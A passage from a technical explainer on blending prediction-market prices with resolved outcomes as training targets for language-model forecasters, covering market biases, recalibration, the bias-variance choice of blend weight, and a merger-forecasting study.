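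A second reply is that the average belief is the wrong standard. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", because supporters of prediction markets argue that prices predict events well, and Manski offered no better way to combine traders' information. Predictive accuracy is also the right standard for training labels, so a price that differs from the average belief is harmless if it is close to the true probability. A developer can check that against outcomes.

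### Favourites and longshots

The best-documented error in betting prices is the favourite-longshot bias. Unlikely outcomes (longshots) happen less often than their prices imply and favourites happen more often, so the prices are too close to 50%.

Recent studies have measured the bias on the two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Bürgi and colleagues used 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared the two exchanges by subject and by time to closing. The table also includes the temperature markets that Qiu and Qiu studied, where the prices of favourites were off in the opposite direction. The Kalshi figures for all subjects come from the line Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their data.

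| Market | Price | How often the contract won, relative to its price |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, all subjects (Bürgi and colleagues) | 5 cents | 1.6 points less often |
| Kalshi, all subjects (Bürgi and colleagues) | 95 cents | 1.5 points more often |
| Polymarket, all subjects (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe) | Below 10 cents | 0.2 points less often |
| Polymarket, all subjects (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe) | 90 cents or more | 0.8 points more often |
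| Kalshi politics, 2 days to 1 month before closing (Le) | 70 cents | About 13 points more often |
| Polymarket temperatures, 6 hours before the daily peak (Qiu and Qiu) | 75 to 95 cents | About 10 points less often |

Studies of this bias often report investment returns, which make the error in a probability label look larger than it is. Buyers of Kalshi contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses buyers 40% of their stake on average before fees, even though its price is only two percentage points too high.

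An average return can even have the wrong sign for correcting a price. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted every Polymarket contract equally, longshots lost 6.3% on average, yet they won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. This can happen because a return divides each error by the price, so the cheapest contracts have the most influence on the average. When the researchers weighted each event equally, however many contracts it had, longshots gained 4.1%. A developer should therefore measure the bias in percentage points and give each question the weight it will have in training.

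The political figure in the table also depends on weighting. Le weighted each price by the number of contracts traded, so very large trades dominate. If every trade counts equally, Le's estimates imply that a 70-cent political contract two days to a week before closing wins about 75% of the time, instead of 83%. Bürgi and colleagues gave each contract's daily price equal weight and found no clear tendency for Kalshi's political prices to be too close to 50%. A volume-weighted average usually reduces noise, but it may therefore be a poor choice for political questions on Kalshi. Weighting made much less difference on Polymarket, although Le found political prices too close to 50% there as well.

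Pricing errors vary with a market's subject and the time left before it resolves. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the usual bias in politics and cryptocurrency but not in sports. In the temperature markets, longshots were overpriced by about 0.9 points two days ahead, and the much larger error in favourites appeared in the last 12 hours. Qiu and Qiu suggest that traders become too confident in the leading temperature range once most others have been ruled out.

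### Risk, interest and fees

Investors may also demand payment for bearing risk. In the merger example, suppose they believe the deal has an 85% chance of closing. The expected value of the share is 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 35 = 47.75. If they will pay only 47 because of the risk, the formula gives 0.80, so a 1.6% discount on the share lowers the label by five percentage points. In a prediction market, hedging can raise the label instead. An importer who would lose money from a new tariff may pay more than the fair price for a contract that pays out if the tariff comes in.

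Interest can keep the market price of a distant event away from its true probability. Suppose an event a year away has a true probability of 0.95 and money earns 5% elsewhere. Buying Yes beats that return only if Yes costs less than 0.95/1.05, or 0.905, and buying No beats it only if Yes costs more than 0.952. Between those prices, a trader who knows the true probability has no reason to correct the market, so the price can be 4.5 points too low but only 0.2 points too high. For an event with a probability of 0.05, the price can be 4.5 points too high for the same reason.

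This could explain part of the favourite-longshot bias. Le found that prices on Kalshi were closer to 50% at long horizons, on average across subjects. But Bürgi and colleagues still found the bias in closing prices, when the interest left to earn is negligible. Their model reproduces the bias with modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities.

The effect of fees depends on how the exchange charges them. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts from a model in which the price equals the true probability. A fee on winnings generally breaks that equality, while an equal trading fee on both sides preserves it. During the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged traders who accepted an existing offer $0.07 × m(1 − m) per contract, where m is the price in dollars. This is at most 1.75 cents before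 rounding. Le calculated that the fee averages 1.2 to 1.3 cents and differs little between subjects, so it cannot explain why political prices are so much less accurate than sports prices.

### Wide spreads, thin trading and wash trades

A wide gap between the quotes leaves the label uncertain. If the quotes are 0.40 and 0.60, the midpoint of 0.50 could be ten points from any price at which someone would trade. Bürgi and colleagues dropped contracts whose final gap exceeded 20 cents or whose total trading was less than $1,000.

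These filters remove prices based on only a few people's trades, but they do not remove the favourite-longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues split the remaining contracts into five groups by volume and found the bias in all five. It was strongest in the group with the least trading, but it did not shrink steadily as volume rose. They measured volume at closing, and nobody knows that figure when the forecast is due. A developer who will use the same rule on live questions should count only trading up to the time of the price.

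Wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look active, can help a thin market pass a volume filter. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for accounts that traded mostly with a few others. For each account, they squared each trading partner's share of its volume and added up the squares. They excluded purchases by accounts that scored 0.5 or more, where 0.5 is the score of an account that splits its trading equally between two partners. The rule removed 17.7% of accounts but only 3.9% of the money spent. The filter is rough because an honest account with very few trades can also fail it.

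### Repairing the price

The first step is to store the time of every price, along with the quotes, the recent volume and the method of calculation. Recorded times can be less exact than they look. The times in Le's Polymarket data were estimated from blockchain records with an error of about three hours, so Le did not rely on results for the last three hours before closing. Qiu and Qiu's price for six hours before the temperature peak averages trades from half an hour before that time to half an hour after it. That average can't be known until the window ends, so a developer should date such a price by the end of its window.

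Second, the developer filters out prices with wide bid-ask spreads, little recent trading or signs of wash trading. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive, the developer then divides each price by the sum of the prices.

The last step is recalibration, which uses earlier resolved questions to learn how prices relate to outcomes. Platt scaling, a common method, does this with two numbers, a and b:

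ln[m*/(1 − m*)] = a + b × ln[m/(1 − m)],

where m* is the corrected probability. The developer chooses a and b to give the best log score on the earlier questions. If a is 0 and b is 1, the price stays the same. A value of b above 1 moves prices away from 50%, a value below 1 moves them towards it, and a shifts all of them up or down.

For Kalshi's political contracts between two days and a month before closing, Le estimated b at 1.83. A price of 0.70 has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Ignoring a, we raise these odds to the power 1.83 and get 4.71, a probability of about 0.83. For weather contracts three to six hours before closing, b was 0.73, and the same calculation converts a price of 0.85 to a probability of 0.78.

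Results vary widely. Jajal and colleagues applied Platt scaling to their merger probabilities and tested the scaled probabilities on later deals. The Brier score, weighted to give failed and successful deals equal total weight, improved from 0.229 to 0.199. The whole gain came from better calibration, as expected, because Platt scaling with a positive b doesn't change how the deals rank by risk.

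Prices were well calibrated in the basketball markets that Jia and colleagues studied, and recalibrating them with a more flexible curve helped little. Qiu and Qiu also fitted a flexible curve, using temperature markets up to May 2026, and found no clear gain in July. The ten-point error in their data affected only a small group of high-priced contracts, so correcting it could barely improve the average score.

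A correction may also fail to transfer between subjects. Le's model of how b varies predicted b fairly well for held-out combinations of subject, time to closing and trade size, but poorly for subjects excluded entirely from the fit. A developer should therefore fit a and b on questions of the same kind with a similar time to closing, then test them on later questions. If the score does not improve, the uncorrected price is the safer label.

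### Checking prices against outcomes

A calibration table lists the gap between the price and the share of contracts that resolved yes for each price band, while the expected calibration error averages those gaps. The table shows which prices need correction and whether the correction worked. For example, Le's smoothed estimates show that among Kalshi contracts priced at 0.75, the share that resolved yes was 0.89 for politics and 0.69 for weather.

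Small errors take many events to detect. With 75 independent events priced near 0.75, the share of yes answers has a standard error of five points, so a ten-point gap is barely distinguishable from chance. Detecting a two-point gap takes almost 1,900 events. Several contracts on the same election are not independent events, and neither are thousands of trades in one contract. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors were roughly 50 times as large as when he treated every trade as independent.

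### Checking for predictable drift

A sound series of probabilities should be a martingale, which means it should not drift predictably. A forecaster who says 60% today and expects to say 70% tomorrow should already say 70%. A forecast of 60% can still move. If a poll due tomorrow has a 40% chance of raising it to 75% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 50%, the average forecast after the poll is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50 = 60%.

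To test for drift, a developer can check whether anything known today, such as the current price or its latest change, predicts the next price change. The test also works on unresolved questions. Last traded prices can fail it merely because they bounce between the buying and selling quotes, so it is better to use the midpoint of the two quotes. Jia and colleagues ran a related check on basketball prices six hours before each game. They trained a model to adjust the price using recent price moves, trading volume and other market data, but the adjustments did not make the probabilities more accurate.

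Drift and calibration are closely linked because the price settles at 0 or 1. If political contracts at 70 cents win 83% of the time, their prices must rise by 13 cents on average by the time they settle.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, turn the no-drift rule into a test of how often a forecast should climb high for an event that never happens. Suppose the probability starts at p₀ and moves without jumps until it ends at 0 or 1. It must reach a higher level x with probability p₀/x, because only then does its average stay at p₀. Once at x, the event still fails with probability 1 − x. Dividing by the overall chance of failure, 1 − p₀, gives

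P(reaches x, given that the event fails) = [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × [(1 − x)/x].

If an event starts at 50% and eventually fails, the chance that its forecast reached 90% along the way is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. In a two-team game, the eventual loser should also reach 90% in about 11% of games, provided neither team starts above 90%. A few prices of 0.90 on events that failed therefore don't show that a market is bad. Real forecasts move in jumps, which can only lower these frequencies, so frequencies clearly above 11% are a warning sign.

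Pipping-Gamón and Wyner applied the test to win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published during games from 2018 to 2024. These probabilities come from statistical models, but the same test applies to prices. For each game, they calculated how unusual the loser's highest probability was. Peaks that should occur in at most 10% of games occurred in 8.6% of 1,832 American football games and 13.1% of 8,261 basketball games. The football forecasts passed the overall test, while the basketball forecasts clearly failed it. Overreaction to events in the game or errors in the published data could explain the failure.

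The test checks only for too many extremes. Prices that stay too close to 50%, like those in Le's political markets, would tend to produce too few extremes and could easily pass, so a developer also needs the calibration table.

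## How the blend weight changes variance and calibration

The blended target z = (1 − w)y + wm mixes a noisy outcome y with a steadier market price m that may be biased. Raising the blend weight w therefore reduces the error from noise but increases the error from any bias in the price. Few experiments have varied w, but a short calculation gives the size of both effects and shows how the best weight depends on the number of similar questions in the training data. Below, f is the model's forecast.

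### The forecast that a blend teaches

Under the Brier score, the best forecast for an input x is the average target among questions with that input. The average outcome is the true probability p. Write b for the price's average error given x, so that the average price is p + b. The average blended target is then

E[z | x] = (1 − w)p + w(p + b) = p + wb.

Suppose the true probability is 0.30 and the price averages 0.35. With enough data, a model trained on outcomes learns to forecast 0.30, one trained on an equal blend learns 0.325, and one trained on the price learns 0.35. The miscalibration grows in proportion to w, the weight on the price. The log score leads to the same forecasts, because its penalty for a fractional target is a weighted average of the penalties for yes and no.

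A bias of b at blend weight w raises the expected Brier score by (wb)², so a small bias has little effect on accuracy. A five-point bias adds 0.0025 at full weight and 0.0006 at half weight. For comparison, training on outcomes improved the Brier score by 0.021 in the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues.

### When the price adds no bias

The bias b is zero if the traders know everything in the model's input and the price is the correct probability given all they know. If they also have information that isn't in the input, the price will differ from p on individual questions but still average p, so the model learns p at every blend weight.

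The same is true of a forward-shifted price, which is a market price taken some days after the forecast date. In the earlier polling example, a developer who labels today's question with tomorrow's price gets a label of 0.75 or 0.50, and the labels still average 0.60. Jajal and colleagues use the price seven days after the forecast date because trading just after a merger announcement is often noisy.

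A theorem in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) covers the case where w is 1. Scoring forecasts by their squared distance from a proxy is strictly proper exactly when the proxy's average equals the true probability. Its individual values can differ from that probability.

A price can be well calibrated overall and still be biased for particular inputs. Suppose traders price a group of merger contracts at 0.30, and 30% of the mergers go through. For each merger, the model's input includes a regulatory filing that the traders have overlooked. Half the filings are favourable, and those mergers have a 40% chance of going through, while the rest have a 20% chance. The price is ten points too low for the first half and ten points too high for the second. A model trained on an equal blend of outcome and price forecasts 0.35 and 0.25, so it makes only half the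 adjustment that the filing justifies. A model trained on the price alone learns to ignore the filing, even though using it would make the forecasts more accurate than the market's.

### How noisy the blended target is

Let q be the best forecast possible from the traders' information. The market price is q plus the bias b plus random noise with variance s². The noise includes the jumps between buying and selling quotes described in the previous section.

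Once q is fixed, the outcome is a weighted coin flip with variance q(1 − q). The blend multiplies the outcome by 1 − w and the price noise by w, so their variances shrink by the squares of those numbers. The value of q also varies between questions that look identical to the model, because the traders know things it does not. Adding the three parts gives

Var(z | x) = V + (1 − w)²R + w²s²,

where V is the variance of q and R is the average of q(1 − q), both for a given input.

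In the polling example, if the label is tomorrow's price, V is 0.015 and R is 0.225. Their sum, 0.24, is the variance of the outcome. If the price has no noise of its own, an equal blend of price and outcome reduces the total to 0.071, because halving the outcome's weight cuts R's contribution by three quarters.

No blend weight can reduce V, because the news that moves the price also changes the probability of the event. When the poll raises the price to 0.75, the event has become more likely too. Using a later price moves variance from R to V, until the event resolves and the price equals the outcome.

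### The best weight for n questions

Suppose the training data contain n comparable, independent questions, and the model's forecast ends up at the average of their targets. That average has a bias of wb, and its variance is the variance above divided by n. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

w²b² + [V + (1 − w)²R + w²s²]/n.

The error is lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero, so

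2wb² + [−2(1 − w)R + 2ws²]/n = 0.

Multiplying by n/2 and collecting the terms in w gives the best weight:

w* = R/(R + s² + nb²).

In this example, the true probability is 0.30 and traders have no information beyond the model's inputs, so V is 0 and R is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The price has a bias of 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The last three columns give the typical (root-mean-square) error of the forecast.

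| Comparable questions | Best weight on the price | Outcomes only | Price only | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.102 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.014 |

Blending helps most when the outcomes and the price give about equally accurate estimates. At 100 questions, the best blend has an error a quarter lower than outcomes alone. Matching that error with outcomes alone would take about 183 questions. In the die example from the first section, an equal mix of the bookmaker's price and the average of 125 rolls would have a typical error of 0.024, compared with 0.033 for either alone.

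The weight does not have to be exact. With 100 questions, any weight from 0.23 to 0.68 gives an error within 10% of the lowest possible.

The size of the bias matters much more. With 100 questions, the best weight is 0.76 for a bias of 0.025 and 0.17 for a bias of 0.10. If the price has no bias, the best weight is 0.99 however many questions there are.

*Causal Effect Estimation from Observational and Interventional Data* (2023) uses the same calculation to combine experiments, which give unbiased estimates, with observational data, which may give biased ones. It derives the weight that minimizes squared bias plus variance. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) studies the harder problem in which the size of the bias is unknown and may not shrink as data accumulate.

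A developer who knew b exactly would subtract it from every price and put almost all the weight on the corrected price. The b in the formula is therefore the error that remains after recalibration, and its size is uncertain.

### Where the assumptions fail

Here n is the number of questions comparable to the one being forecast, not the size of the dataset. In a set of 10,000 questions, n might be in the hundreds for monthly inflation figures and close to 1 for a coup. Nobody can count exactly how many questions effectively inform a given forecast, because a language model learns from thousands of different questions at once and some of what it learns carries over from one subject to another.

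Questions are also often related. If each pair of outcomes in the example has a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 outcomes is only as reliable as the average of about nine independent ones, and the best weight on the price rises from 0.45 to 0.90. But if the same random noise affects all 100 prices, perhaps because one large trader moved them together, it doesn't average out. It acts like extra bias and lowers the best weight to 0.30.

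The formula also assumes the price has the same bias on all n questions. If the price is too high on some and too low on others, and nothing in the input predicts which, the errors partly cancel and belong in s² instead of b. If the input predicts the direction, as with the overlooked filing, the model learns a different error for each group of questions.

Finally, training has to make the model's forecasts converge to the average target. Standard GRPO does not, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shifts the target, as explained in the section on outcomes.

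### A simulation with a later price

Lee and colleagues compared three possible labels in a simulation: the price when the question is asked, a later price and the outcome. Their example is a question asked in December about whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June. The result of an early test in February changes the chance that the flight will succeed.

In the simulation, traders misjudge the chance of a good test and the chance of a successful flight after each test result. Part of each error is common to all traders, and part depends on who is trading. Lee and colleagues drew N labels of each kind, averaged them and measured the squared distance between the average and the true probability.

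The price at question time was the best target with few labels, and the outcome was best with many. When the market was more biased, the outcome became the best target with fewer labels. The later price usually fell between the two, but it could be the best target with a moderate number of labels if traders had badly misjudged the chance of a good test.

The formulas for bias and variance produce the same pattern. Suppose a good test has a true chance of 0.5, and the flight succeeds with probability 0.8 after a good test and 0.2 after a bad one. The true probability at question time is 0.50. Traders put the chance of a good test at 0.6 and overestimate both success rates by 0.03, so their price is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.23 = 0.59. After the test, the price is 0.83 or 0.23. The traders' mistake about the test no longer matters, and the bias has fallen from 0.09 to 0.03, but the label now depends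 on the test result. Without other noise, the mean squared errors are:

| Label | Mean squared error after N questions | Best of the three when N is |
|---|---|---|
| Price at question time | 0.0081 | 12 or less |
| Price after the test | 0.0009 + 0.09/N | 13 to 177 |
| Outcome | 0.25/N | 178 or more |

Lee and colleagues tested each label separately and did not train a forecasting model, so the simulation supports the trade-off but gives little evidence of how large the bias is in real markets. The advantage of the later price also depends on the kind of mistake traders make. If they had judged the test correctly and erred only on the success rates, waiting would have added variance without reducing the bias.

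### A similar crossover among human forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues found a comparable switch in real forecasts on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied geopolitical forecasts to the US intelligence community. Their proxy was the average forecast on each question, moved away from 0.50 by a fixed formula that turns 0.70 into 0.84.

They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common and tested how reliably a small set of questions could identify the better forecaster in each pair. They checked the results against a separate set of 30 resolved questions. Scoring against the proxy worked slightly better than scoring against outcomes with up to four questions, but worse with more. With 30 questions, scoring against outcomes identified the better forecaster with an estimated probability of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the proxy.

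Witkowski and colleagues attribute the proxy's early advantage to lower variance and its lower ceiling to bias. With a single question, scoring against the outcome favours whoever gave that outcome the highest probability. The crossover at about five questions does not apply to training, because the task was to rank people and the proxy came from the forecasters' own answers instead of a market.

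### Blending labels or blending losses

A developer can blend the outcome and the price into one label, or score the forecast against each separately and blend the two scores. For the Brier score, these methods are equivalent:

(1 − w)(f − y)² + w(f − m)² = (f − z)² + w(1 − w)(y − m)².

The last term does not contain the forecast f, so it has no effect on the gradient. Both methods have the gradient 2(f − z), which pushes the forecast towards z. In reinforcement learning, the extra term is the same for every response to a question, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group average. The term does change the reported loss, so raw training losses are not comparable between the two methods. For the log score, the two losses are identical.

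This equivalence holds only if both parts use the same scoring rule. Lee and colleagues suggest combining an outcome-based reward with a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for distance from the market price. If the reward is the Brier score and the penalty amounts to a log score against the price, the effective blend weight depends on the forecast. With a penalty coefficient of 0.5, the price gets half the weight when the model forecasts 50%, but 84% of the weight when it forecasts 5%. The price therefore has the most influence on extreme forecasts, where the favourite-longshot bias can make a price too high by a large fraction of its value.

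### The market as a teacher

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar choice in knowledge distillation, where a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's probabilities. These probabilities are called soft labels, as opposed to hard labels of 0 and 1. A developer who trains on market prices uses the market as the teacher.

In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) prove that replacing hard labels with the true probabilities, which a perfect teacher would supply, leaves the loss's expected value unchanged but lowers its variance, unless the outcomes are certain given the input or the student's loss does not depend on the outcome. They also trained a simple linear model on between 5 and 500 artificial examples with known probabilities. Training on the true probabilities gave much better accuracy than training on hard labels when examples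 were few, and the gap narrowed as the number grew.

For an imperfect teacher, Menon and colleagues' bound on the squared error in the training loss has two parts. One is a variance divided by the number of examples, and the other depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the truth and does not shrink with more examples. The error formula for a blend has the same structure. Menon and colleagues warn that their bound may be loose, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

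In their next experiment, they moved the true probabilities towards or away from 50% without ever crossing it. All the teachers therefore picked the same winners, but students learned best from the undistorted one. The favourite-longshot bias distorts betting prices in this way. A market that almost always favours the right side can still be a poor source of labels if its prices are too close to 50%.

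*Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that a student trained only on a teacher's probabilities can inherit the teacher's errors. The paper uses the real labels to correct the loss. A full correction removes the teacher's bias but can greatly increase the variance, so the paper applies a correction that balances bias and variance. With the Brier score, fully correcting the loss (f − m)² gives the gradient 2(f − y), which is the same as training on outcomes alone. A correction of strength 1 − w gives 2(f − z), which is the same as training on the blended target.

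Label smoothing softens hard labels without a teacher by mixing each label with equal probabilities for all possible answers. For a yes/no question, this is the same as blending the label with a market price that is always 0.50. In the example with a true probability of 0.30, that price has a bias of 0.20, so its best weight at 100 questions is only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the real price. Smoothing reduces noise as a real price does, but it adds no information about the event.

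The best weight may also differ from one example to the next. In *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021) split the gradient from a soft label into two opposing parts, one that fits the hard label and one that restrains the fit. Training the teacher with label smoothing raised the number of training images for which the restraining part was larger from 15,000–18,000 to about 25,000. The students' accuracy fell from about 75% to 74.5%, still above the 73.3% from hard labels alone.

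Excluding those images from distillation also hurt accuracy, so Zhou and colleagues reduced the weight on the images' soft labels instead of dropping them. They assume from earlier experiments that soft labels reduce variance, but do not prove it. The blend formula gives a separate reason to vary the weight, since the bias, price noise and number of comparable cases differ between questions.

### Why a blend can improve calibration

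If a model learns the average target perfectly, a biased price can only harm its calibration, as the first formula in this section suggests. With limited data, however, training on outcomes can cause worse miscalibration than training on the price, because the model fits chance variation in the outcomes.

In the extreme case, a large model that sees the same questions repeatedly can memorise each label. Suppose the true probability is always 0.30, the price is always 0.35, and the model answers each new question with the label of the most similar training question.

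| Training target | Forecasts on new questions | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 or 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Equal blend | 0.175 or 0.675 | 0.20 | 0.263 |
| Price only | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.2125 |

The events happen 30% of the time whatever the model forecasts, so forecasts of 0 and 1 are both badly calibrated. The equal blend halves the calibration error even though its average forecast is 2.5 points too high. A model that memorises in effect learns from one comparable question at a time, so n is 1, and the formula for the best weight then puts nearly all the weight on the price.

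A milder version of this problem occurs without memorisation. The earlier example used a group of 20 comparable questions. Across many such groups, all with a true probability of 0.30, some will by chance contain nine yes outcomes and others only three. A model trained on outcomes will therefore forecast 0.45 for some groups and 0.15 for others. Its forecasts will miss the true probability by about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.04 for the best blend.

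Lee and colleagues warn that training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data, which they regard as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Jajal and colleagues give a similar reason for blending. They argue that hard labels encourage overconfident forecasts, especially when a deal is far from resolution.

Large models are particularly prone to this problem because they have far more parameters than a forecasting dataset has questions. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 result for linear regression in which a well-chosen teacher could improve on direct training when there were fewer examples than parameters, but no teacher could when there were more. Large language models fall into the first case, but they are not linear regressions, so the result only suggests that soft labels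 can help them.

A blend limits the damage from memorisation but does not prevent it. The blended label is above the price when the event happened and below it when it did not, so a model can still memorise which events occurred. Stopping training early, or using each question only once as Turtel and colleagues did, reduces the memorisation itself. A developer can combine either method with a blend, and the less the model memorises, the less weight the price needs.

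## Blended targets in use and how to set the weight

At least two research groups have trained language models on a mix of outcomes and crowd or market probabilities, but neither compared a range of weights. Most of the evidence on varying the mix comes from temporal-difference learning, an older method that trains earlier predictions toward later ones. Developers of game-playing programs face a similar choice between training on the result of a game and training on the program's own evaluation of a position.

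### Keeping the answer near the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on forecasts that language models had written themselves. They compared these with crowd forecasts from five platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus, and built the training answers in four steps:

1. Generate 16 forecasts for each question and date, using two models, two sets of news articles and four prompts.
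2. Keep only the forecasts with a better Brier score than the crowd's.
3. Discard any forecast more than 15 points from the crowd's.
4. Average each remaining forecast with the crowd's and use the result as the target.

Suppose the crowd says 60% and the event happens. A forecast of 70% is kept and becomes a target of 65%. A forecast of 55% fails step 2, and one of 80% fails step 3. The averaging in step 4 halves each forecast's distance from the crowd, so no target is more than 7.5 points from the crowd, although Lee and colleagues describe the rule as a 15-point band between the crowd forecast and the outcome. Of 73,632 generated forecasts, 13,253 met the conditions, and Halawi and colleagues trained on the most recent 6,000.

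The 65% target equals a blended target with a weight of 0.875 on the crowd, because it covers an eighth of the distance from 60% to 100%. This equivalent weight differs from question to question, which can bias the targets. If a crowd forecast of 80% is exactly right, the labels in an ordinary blend with a weight of 0.75 on the crowd still average 80%, because a yes raises the label by 5 points and a no lowers it by 20. Under the rule of Halawi and colleagues, the label never moves 20 points. If it typically moves 5 points in either direction, it averages 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 75 = 83%.

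The rule can therefore make the model somewhat overconfident even when the crowd is right, although Halawi and colleagues added steps 3 and 4 to prevent this. Their finished system was well calibrated on the test questions, but that is weak evidence about the targets because the system combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from a model without this training.

### A penalty for leaving the price

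Lee and colleagues propose subtracting a price penalty from the outcome reward. The penalty is a coefficient times the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart the forecast and price distributions are. In one common form, for a price of 0.60, the divergence is 0.005 at a forecast of 0.65 and 0.105 at 0.80. With a coefficient of 0.5, the penalty for forecasting 0.80 is 0.052.

Lee and colleagues suggest a smaller coefficient for markets with few participants. A coefficient of 0.1 would cut that loss to 0.010. Questions without a market have no penalty, so a developer can train on questions with and without a market together. This is a proposal, and they did not train a model with it.

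Under the best-weight formula from the previous section, random noise in a thin market should reduce the price's weight only slightly. In the earlier example with 100 comparable questions, raising the price's noise from 5 to 20 points lowers the best weight only from 0.45 to 0.42, because a single outcome is still far noisier. A larger bias matters much more, so a developer should check whether thin markets have larger systematic errors, as Kalshi's least-traded contracts did.

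Lee and colleagues also mention giving the model the price and information about the market's reliability as inputs. Training on outcomes can then teach the model how far to trust the price, but the trained forecaster will need a price for every new question.

### Forecasting mergers with a blended label

The most detailed test of a blended target comes from Jajal and colleagues. They collected 1,648 takeover bids for listed companies from 2022 to 2025, leaving out small deals, such as those worth less than $1 billion. About 84% closed as announced. They chose their settings using the earlier deals, then trained the final model on all 1,244 deals announced up to January 2025. They tested it on the 404 later deals, which covered 42 countries.

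For each deal, 12 research agents researched topics such as financing, regulation and shareholders, using only documents available by the forecast date. Jajal and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o to turn the findings into a report and probabilities for three outcomes: the deal closes as announced, a higher bid replaces it, or it fails without a higher bid.

The label for failure blends the outcome with the market-implied probability, calculated from the share price as described earlier:

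z_fail = w(1 − m₇) + (1 − w)y_fail.

Here m₇ is the implied chance of a good result for shareholders, measured seven days after the forecast date, and y_fail is 1 if the deal failed and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 0.3 at announcement and falls smoothly to zero as the deal approaches resolution.

Suppose m₇ is 0.85, so the market-implied chance of failure is 0.15. At announcement, the failure label is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.745 if the deal fails and 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 if it closes. If the true chance of failure is also 0.15, the labels have the correct average, 0.15 × 0.745 + 0.85 × 0.045 = 0.15. Their variance is 49% of the outcome's variance, so a weight of 0.3 removes about half of the noise.

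The remaining probability, 0.255 or 0.955, covers the deal closing as announced and a higher bid. The share price doesn't show how to split it between them, so GPT-5 does so after reading an analysis of how the deal turned out.

The model also learned from example reports that another language model wrote with hindsight about which facts had proved important. But the second model was instructed to cite only information available on the forecast date.

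Jajal and colleagues then removed parts of this recipe one at a time. Their main measure was a class-balanced Brier score, which gives failed and successful deals equal total weight. The score is the sum of a calibration error and a discrimination loss, which is lower when the model ranks deals by risk more accurately. This calibration error is a squared gap, so it isn't comparable with the expected calibration errors in earlier sections. Lower is better in every column.

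| Forecaster | Class-balanced Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.112 |
| No price in the target | 0.181 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| Half the training deals | 0.177 | 0.062 | 0.115 |
| No extra copies of terminated deals | 0.170 | 0.058 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| Market price after Platt scaling | 0.199 | 0.016 | 0.183 |

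Including the price improved the score by 0.030, slightly more than the gain from doubling the number of training deals. The difference is statistically significant, although only about 58 test deals failed and they determine half of the score.

Fine-tuning did not make the forecasts closely track the price. Their correlation with the market-implied probability was 0.36, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. A conventional statistical model that received the price as an input had a correlation of 0.75.

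### Where the merger gain came from

The whole gain came from better calibration. The model trained without prices was slightly better at ranking deals by risk: its discrimination loss was 0.100, compared with 0.112 for the model trained with them. Recalibrating the model trained without prices might have given some or all of the same benefit, but Jajal and colleagues do not report testing this. They did recalibrate the original GPT-4o, which improved its score from 0.201 to 0.186.

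The study also doesn't compare blending with ordinary label smoothing, which softens the labels without using market prices. Suppose a developer kept the weight of 0.3 but replaced every price with the same 14% chance of failure, roughly the average for all deals. The labels would be 0.742 for a failed deal and 0.042 for a closed one, almost the same as the 0.745 and 0.045 in the example. The price adds information only when it separates safer deals from riskier ones, and the improvement might have come mostly from softening the labels.

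The class-balanced score makes the result harder to interpret. If 85% of deals end well, balancing counts each failure 5.7 times as heavily as each success. For a deal with a true 85% chance of ending well, the forecast with the best expected score is then 50%, so the balanced score rewards overstating the risk of failure. Training on extra copies of terminated deals, most of which were failures, pushes forecasts in that direction, and its improvement in the score came entirely from calibration. An ordinary Brier score for the models with and without the price would show which gave more accurate probabilities.

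Jajal and colleagues report no other starting weight, so the study compares one blend with no blend. The best-weight formula gives 0.3 for a typical deal if the price is biased by about 5.5 points and the model learned from 100 comparable deals. If all 1,244 deals were comparable, a bias of only 1.5 points would give the same weight. Neither the bias nor the number of comparable deals is known, so we cannot use the formula to confirm the choice of 0.3.

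### Changing the weight as resolution approaches

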